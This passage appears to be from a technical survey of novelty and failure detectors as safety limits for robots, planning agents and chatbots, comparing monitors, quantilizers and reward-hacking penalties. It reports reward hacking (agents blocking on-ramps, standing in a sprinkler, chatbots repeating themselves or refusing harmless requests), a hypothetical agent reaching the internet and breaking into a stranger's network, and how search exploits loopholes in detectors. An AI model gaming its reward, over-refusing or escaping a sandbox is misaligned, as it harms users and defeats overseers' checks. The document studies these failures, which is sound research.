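Failure became much easier to predict once the robot began to move. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model on finished runs to predict failure from the type of alteration, the robot's commands so far, and an average of the policy's internal features. Its AUROC rose from 69% after 10 actions to 85% after 60, in runs of up to 220 actions. After 60 actions, the type of alteration alone gave an AUROC of 67%, and the commands alone gave 78%.

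The rate of false alarms depends on how the score is used. With a threshold of 0.5, the score at the 60th action was above the threshold in 71% of the runs that later failed and 13% of those that later succeeded. But by then it had exceeded the threshold at least once in 84% of the failures and 51% of the successes, so a robot that stopped at its first alarm would abandon about half of the runs that would have succeeded.

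### Scores on observations and scores on actions

Römer and colleagues compared the two kinds of score directly. To score observations, they trained a network on successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a second network with fixed random parameters. The trained network's error is small on familiar observations and large on others, so it serves as a novelty score. To score actions, they sampled many short movement plans from the policy for the same moment and measured how scattered the plans were. They used an entropy measure, which stays fairly low when the plans fall into a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

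They calibrated both scores on successful runs, without using any failures. These are averages over the three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table:

| Alarm when | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations are unfamiliar | 89% | 55% | 18% |
| Plans are scattered | 92% | 44% | 25% |
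| Both | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The observation score gave the earliest warnings and the most false alarms. Requiring both signals removed about a third of those false alarms without reducing the number of failures caught, though the warnings came later. Results on a new task would probably be somewhat worse, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's settings by how well they worked on these same five tasks. Each real task also had only 20 test runs.

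They also found that the observation score was higher, on average, in failed runs with a familiar set-up than in successful runs with an altered one. After a robot drops a block, it soon sees a scene it has never seen before. Some of the novelty therefore results from the failure rather than warning of it, as with the CoinRun agent at the empty wall.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, compared a Mahalanobis distance on a policy's last-layer features with a measure of inconsistency in its actions. The policies they monitored plan several movements ahead and then replan before finishing, so consecutive plans overlap. The second measure is the size of the disagreement in the overlap. They averaged results over four groups of simulated tasks:

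| Policy and score | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Detection time (lower is earlier) |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, feature distance | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| X-VLA, inconsistent plans | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| π0.5, feature distance | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| π0.5, inconsistent plans | 0.75 | 0.46 |

(Accuracy here is the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards catching failures with few false alarms. Detection time is averaged over useful thresholds and counts a missed failure as detected at the very end of the run.)

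The feature distance was less accurate with both policies, and it gave earlier warnings with only one of them. On six tasks with real robots, neither score was consistently better. Inconsistent plans were a good sign of trouble when the robot moved jerkily, while the feature distance tended to do better when the robot kept retrying the same action or used a default movement that did not fit the situation.

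*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine scores, some computed from observations, some from actions and some from both. With the best score chosen for each test, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed without an alarm was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures overstate the performance to expect in practice, because nobody knows in advance which score will be best. False alarms can also be much worse than these averages suggest.

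In simulation, thresholds from familiar runs still worked after a camera was knocked upwards, but on real robots they often failed under new conditions. One robot had to fold a crumpled towel that lay next to a blue spatula, and another had to wipe up a spill with a green towel after training only with white and grey ones. Most scores flagged many of the successful runs, sometimes nearly all of them. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions can allow for the change, but somebody has to collect those runs first.

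Xu and colleagues defend the detectors by pointing out that many of the successes in altered conditions were slow or jerky, and they suggest that such runs should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable, and it means the number of false alarms depends heavily on what people are willing to accept. But if the robot wipes up the spill well with a green towel, the towel's colour is still a nuisance feature.

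### Warnings before the mistake

An alarm during a run can still come too late. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model watch videos of failed runs and mark when the mistake first became apparent or, if there was no obvious mistake, when a person would have taken over. They counted only alarms raised by that moment.

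Their measure is the average share of failures caught in time, as the false-alarm rate goes from 0% to 40%. If a detector just raised alarms at random at the start of runs, it would catch the same share of failures as it flagged successes, and so would score 20%. These are the results when the test tasks used skills the detectors had trained on, such as pushing a button or stacking objects, and when they needed a skill held back from training:

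| Detector | Familiar skills | New skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2% | 15.9% |
| Consistency of planned actions | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| SAFE-LSTM, trained on whole runs | 62.5% | 30.1% |
| New method, trained on the steps before a failure | 67.8% | 39.0% |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of these on familiar skills, but on new skills it did worse than random alarms, much as the observation scores in CoinRun did no better than random requests. It measured how much closer a step was to failed training steps than to successful ones, so it was not a pure novelty score. It failed on new skills despite having more information than a novelty score has. The new method did best on new skills, although its score also fell by about 42%.

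Podolinsky and colleagues also chose thresholds meant to guarantee two things at once, a false-alarm rate of at most α and a share of failures caught in time of at least β. If a share π of all runs fail, the probability that an alarm is real is then at least

πβ/(πβ + (1 − π)α).

In their data, where failures were common, this bound was 58% to 71%. With α at 10% and β at 70%, but only one run in a thousand failing, it would be 0.7%. The guarantees hold only for tasks like those used to set the threshold. On unseen tasks, the new procedure kept false alarms within the limit in 40% to 86% of the trials, depending on the limit, while the older calibration methods did so in at most 21%. In 4 to 7 of the 14 trials, the new procedure returned no threshold because it found none that it could guarantee.

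### Smooth movements towards the wrong goal

Most failures in these tests come from a lack of skill. The robot drops something or gets stuck, and its scattered plans or odd positions reveal the failure. The CoinRun agent failed while its features and actions both looked normal, and Seligmann and colleagues warn that their method can miss failures of this kind, such as a robot confidently ignoring its instructions.

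*Sentinel*, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), has two parts. One checks for erratic changes in the robot's planned actions. The other uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to judge whether the robot is making progress on its task. The second part could catch a robot that moves smoothly towards the wrong place, because it checks progress against the task, not past observations. However, it can only check for what its task description includes. The monitor detects failures as they happen and does not predict them.

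Newer benchmarks test an agent's decision to hand over control. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces one in which an agent trains without an expert and must then decide, in changed surroundings, when to let an expert take over. The benchmark includes simulated experts and a range of environments, so researchers can repeat the CoinRun comparison in other settings.

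*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that are missing necessary information. Leading models passed 75% to 89% of the tasks when given complete information, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing. A request with a missing detail can look ordinary, so this problem is closer to ambiguity than to novelty. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones improved both its questions and its results, including in domains outside its training.

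A situation can also look familiar when the stakes have changed. Suppose an AI agent practises breaking into simulated computer systems, and a mistake in the set-up connects it to the internet. If the real systems look like the simulated ones, the novelty score stays low even while the agent breaks into a stranger's network, which is far outside its task.

### An experiment that would settle more

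Researchers could easily vary novelty and harm separately in CoinRun. They would leave the coin at the far right in half of the levels and move it in the other half, then give half of the levels in each group a background the agent has never seen. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels but leads the agent to pursue the wrong goal, while a new background changes most of the screen but leaves the agent's behaviour acceptable as long as it still reaches the coin.

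They would then record, for each level, whether an alarm came before the agent ran past the coin, and compare the results with those from random alarms at the same rate. If the detector gave early alarms in nearly all the levels with a moved coin and in few of those with only a new background, the novelty boundary would pass a hard test. Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that a detector using the agent's own features would fail it. A detector using features from a large pretrained model might do better, but none of these experiments has tried one on this game.

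The robot studies mostly count a run as a success if the robot completed its task. A robot that puts a bowl in the right place but breaks a glass on the way would pass, and an alarm about the glass would count as a false alarm. People who have not seen the novelty scores should instead watch each run and judge whether the outcome was acceptable, and other people should label how unfamiliar the set-up was.

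## Whether the boundary holds when a system searches for the best-scoring outcome

A system that plans compares many possible outcomes and picks the one that scores best on its learned goal, whereas a detector that screens photographs has no effect on which photographs arrive. A novelty limit restricts the system's choice to outcomes that still count as familiar. Harmful outcomes that pass the limit may be very rare, but whenever one scores highest, the system will choose it.

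Suppose a system plans burritos and scores each plan on cost and appearance. A toxic dye that makes old meat look fresh improves both. The novelty limit uses camera images, so burritos with the dye count as familiar. If 1 in 10,000 candidate plans uses the dye, and those plans always score highest, the system will choose one as soon as its search includes one. With n plans drawn at random, the chance of that is

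1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

The last column below gives the same chance with a better detector, which catches 99% of the dyed burritos and so lets through only one such plan in a million.

| Plans searched | Harmful choice, 1 in 10,000 passes | Harmful choice, 1 in 1,000,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

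The better detector lets the system search a hundred times as many plans at the same risk, so a computer fast enough to search that many can bring the risk back to its earlier level. AUROC would hardly reflect this problem, because it is calculated from random pairs of inputs and the dyed burritos are a tiny share of those inputs.

The figures depend on the assumption that the goal score favours the harmful plans. If the score were unrelated to harm, the chosen plan would be harmful one time in 10,000, however long the search ran. If harmful plans tended to score badly, searching would make the system safer. But the score leaves out whatever its designers forgot, and neglecting those things often saves money or effort, so some harmful plans will probably score very well.

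Yudkowsky warned that if people rely on conservative concepts to prevent disasters, a powerful search may find any loophole in what counts as conservative. He allows that the central idea of conservatism might be simple enough to have no loopholes. But even a fairly narrow concept could include a few dangerous outcomes, and a search for the highest-scoring outcome could select one of them.

A learned measure of similarity adds errors of its own. Taylor and colleagues consider using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, to find the important features of the examples. The system would then make new objects that match the examples on those features. They warn that the autoencoder may have adversarial examples, weird objects that it wrongly treats as a match. Training on such objects helps only partly, because people find them hard to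 label and networks trained on many of them still have other adversarial examples.

Even random errors in a novelty score matter more when a system searches over many plans. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero. Among 100 equally novel plans, the lowest score is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low, and among 10,000 it is about 3.9 too low. A search that favours low scores therefore favours plans whose novelty is underestimated.

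### Searching less

One response is to limit the search. Taylor's quantilizer does this by picking at random from the top fraction q of plans under a baseline distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market but whose goal ignores whether it causes a crash.

In the burrito example, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses a dyed burrito 1% of the time, however many plans it could consider. Taking the best of 100 random plans has almost the same effect, as the table shows. In general, a quantilizer makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as under the baseline, and taking the best of n makes it at most n times as likely. People can therefore measure how often harmful plans pass the detector under the baseline, then multiply by 1/q or n to get an upper limit on how often the system will choose one. With an unlimited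 search, that measurement gives almost no information about the plan the system will choose.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The choice is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

Telling a system to stop at the first good-enough plan does not give the same protection. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which easily meets the requirement.

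Quantilizing makes an agent less likely to accomplish difficult tasks. If only one plan in a million accomplishes a task, a quantilizer with q = 1% will pick such a plan at most once in 10,000 attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) does not expect limits on optimization to be worthwhile, because they restrict all of an agent's planning.

The limit also weakens over a series of choices, as it did for Taylor's large batches of burritos. An agent can stay close to normal at every step and still end up somewhere very unusual.

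### Unusual actions and unusual states

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tested whether penalizing unusual actions works better than penalizing the unusual states they lead to. They start from a base policy, an existing and reasonable way of choosing actions, such as typical human driving. A proxy reward is one that correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the base policy. They define reward hacking as a case where an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

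In their traffic simulator, for example, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward rises as total commuting time falls. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes in ordinary traffic. An agent trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps stood still.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of failure. If r is the correlation between the two rewards, and both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

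true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

χ² measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is. It is calculated by dividing the agent's frequency for each combination of state and action by the base policy's, averaging this ratio over the combinations that the agent meets, and subtracting 1. Taylor's bits of unnaturalness use the maximum of the same ratio instead of the average.

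The bound shows how much better a proxy has to be when the search is harder. Suppose an agent makes a single choice and its proxy reward is normally distributed. A random choice from the top half has a χ² of 1 and an average proxy improvement of 0.80, so the bound guarantees a true improvement if r is above about 0.60. A random choice from the top 1% has a χ² of 99 and an average proxy improvement of 2.67, so r has to be above about 0.96. These thresholds are for the worst case, and a weaker proxy might work well in practice.

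They trained agents in four simulators. Besides traffic, there was a pandemic in which the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy ignores some political costs, and a diabetes patient for whom the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. These are the median true rewards from five training runs, where higher is better (traffic and glucose in thousands):

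| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on unusual actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on unusual states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on unusual states and actions together | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse in the second row. Penalties that included states improved on the base policy in the pandemic and for the diabetes patient, but the action penalty did not. In traffic, however, the state penalty alone did worse than the action penalty. Of the three, only the combined penalty clearly beat the base policy everywhere.

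The diabetes example shows why checking individual actions can miss an unusual outcome. Suppose the base policy gives the lower of two insulin doses half the time, and a new policy gives it 60% of the time. No single dose is unusual. But after 1,000 doses the new policy will have given about 600 low ones, more than six standard deviations above the base policy's average. If the patient's blood sugar depends on the total, it will be far outside the usual range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a true improvement in general.

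A second network estimated how unusual each state was. It was trained to tell the agent's states from the base policy's, and its training continued as the agent changed. An ordinary novelty detector learns only from familiar examples, but this network also learns from the agent's states, so it can estimate the ideal score, p_ood(x)/p_id(x). It can also correct its mistakes, because if the agent moves to a state that the network wrongly treats as familiar, the network soon has many examples of that state to learn from. This is a good answer to the worry about a fixed similarity measure, but the correction comes only after the agent has visited the state. The delay is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world the first mistake, such as a poisoned burrito, could hurt someone before the network is corrected.

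The table also somewhat overstates how well the penalties work, because it shows each one at the strength that gave the highest true reward. In practice nobody can measure the true reward to choose that strength, although the combined penalty worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

Penalties on actions and penalties on states are equivalent for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because the answer does not affect which prompt the chatbot receives. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

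### Outliers in a reward model

Developers often train chatbots to score well on a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons of answers. A chatbot trained too hard on these scores may repeat itself, refuse harmless requests or go off topic while its reward keeps rising. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that such answers appear as outliers in the reward model's internal representation, if it is the right kind of representation.

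Their reward model squeezes each answer X through an information bottleneck, a short list of numbers S. If Y is the preference that people expressed, training maximizes

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards keeping whatever helps to predict the preference, and the second penalizes keeping anything else. The weight β sets the balance.

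They then trained a chatbot with an ordinary reward model and looked at its answers in the bottleneck's representation. To compute an index of reward hacking, they grouped the answers into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer the chatbot had given before this training. They multiplied each distance by the cluster's size and added up the results. The index jumped between training steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, classified most of the outlying answers as reward hacking.

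Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, using four language models, 15 datasets and the Mahalanobis distance from the earlier answers. Hacked answers were again much further away, while normal answers from the trained chatbot stayed close to the earlier ones. Most of the harmless changes from training therefore had little effect on the score, whereas harmless changes in photographs often raised novelty scores.

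Whether outliers indicated hacking depended on both the representation and the distance formula. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's features did not reliably indicate hacking. Even in the bottleneck's representation, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily when the researchers measured straight-line distance.

Most of this evidence consists of plots, without rates of false alarms or misses. GPT-4 checked only for repetition, excessive caution and irrelevance, which are all visible in the text. The detection statistic uses an extra transformation that makes hacked answers stand out more.

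Watching for outliers does not yet test the limit under search, because the chatbot was trying to please a different reward model. The 2025 work comes closer. It trains the chatbot to maximize

reward − γ · (Mahalanobis distance),

so the search now favours answers that score well and still look familiar. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the penalized chatbot to one without the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons on prompts about harmful subjects, and preferred the other in 16.3%. On ordinary requests for help, where there had been little visible hacking to prevent, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%.

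The researchers also compared their distance penalty with the usual penalty, which keeps the probabilities of the chatbot's words close to their earlier values. GPT-4 preferred the distance penalty by 57.0% to 13.0% on requests for help and by 30.0% to 24.2% on harmful subjects. The usual penalty also discourages harmless rewording, much as a novelty score on pixels flags purple light.

The distances also stayed low throughout training, but this is weak evidence because the chatbot was trained to keep them low. GPT-4's preferences are better evidence because GPT-4 did not use the distances to form them. They suggest that this limit held under a moderate amount of search, which consisted of a single pass through the training prompts with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

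The bottleneck could make things worse for harms that the comparisons don't cover. If no comparison depended on whether a recipe was poisonous, the second term would encourage the model to discard that information, and the model could then place a poisonous recipe among the safe ones.

### Lava that was absent in training

Miao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the distance penalty. Suppose the true reward of an answer x is a weighted sum of its features h(x), and the comparisons narrow the weights down to a region around the best estimate. The lowest reward that any weights in the region could give x is

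estimated reward − √B · √(h(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x)),

where B describes the size of the region and Σ how the features of familiar answers vary. The second square root is a Mahalanobis distance, measured from zero, which they take to be the average of the familiar features. Under these assumptions, the answers furthest from the familiar ones are also those on which the plausible rewards can disagree most, so novelty and ambiguity coincide.

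*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is an earlier method that uses the same kind of caution. It treats the reward that a designer writes down as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The designer never thinks of lava, which covers 5% of the test map.

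The robot considers many possible true rewards and gives more weight to those under which the designer's reward would have produced good behaviour on the training map. Because that map has no lava, a reward that penalizes lava fits as well as one that ignores it, so the robot remains unsure about lava. It then chooses the route with the best worst case under the plausible rewards, which goes around the lava.

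The method also worked when the robot had no feature for lava. In that version, each patch of ground produced 50 sensor readings, and the designer's reward came from a linear fit to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain. The robot still mostly avoided the lava, because some of the plausible rewards based on those readings penalized it. Results were much worse when a classifier first labelled every patch as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava as target, so the robot received the same input for that lava as for a real target.

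Worst-case planning needs a reference point because a reward is good or bad only relative to something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and the best was the average of the features that the robot would have met on the training map. When the robot was unsure, it fell back on situations like those in training, which is close to a novelty limit. They point out that such a robot would also avoid good things it hadn't seen before, as novelty limits usually do, even a giant pot of gold. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. Like KWIK, the method also depends on having roughly the right answer among its candidates.

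### What the score is computed from

The general formula looks better here than it did on photographs, since a distance or a density ratio can keep an agent from bad outcomes while it searches, at least in simulators and short training runs. But these successes give little support for a limit on raw inputs. The states in the diabetes simulator include the patient's blood sugar, so a novelty score on states responds to the harm itself. The reward model's features come from people's judgments of answers, and those judgments were about the faults that GPT-4 later looked for.

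The chatbot results are harder to classify because the text of an answer is both the input to the novelty score and part of the outcome. Repetition makes the text itself bad, but a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine harms people when they follow it, and nothing in these experiments suggests that such an answer would be an outlier. A score on outcomes would therefore have to include a prediction of what happens to the reader.

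Researchers could test this in the diabetes simulator. They would build two detectors with the same formula and the same familiar runs, one using hourly sensor readings and the other using the simulated patient's full condition. Other people would add several kinds of harm without telling the researchers, such as dangerously low blood sugar between readings. For each detector, a planner would then pick the best-scoring accepted run from one candidate, then from 100, 10,000 and a million. The researchers would count how often the chosen run was harmful.

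If harmful choices became common with the sensor detector but stayed rare with the other detector, the score would have to be computed on outcomes. If they became common with both, a distance score would not be enough even with a detailed description of the outcome. If they stayed rare with both, search would be less of a threat than the dyed burritos suggest. The largest searches matter most for this test. *Embedded Agency* argues that new ways for a proxy to fail tend to appear as optimization increases, and the index in the first InfoRM experiments did not jump until after step 600.
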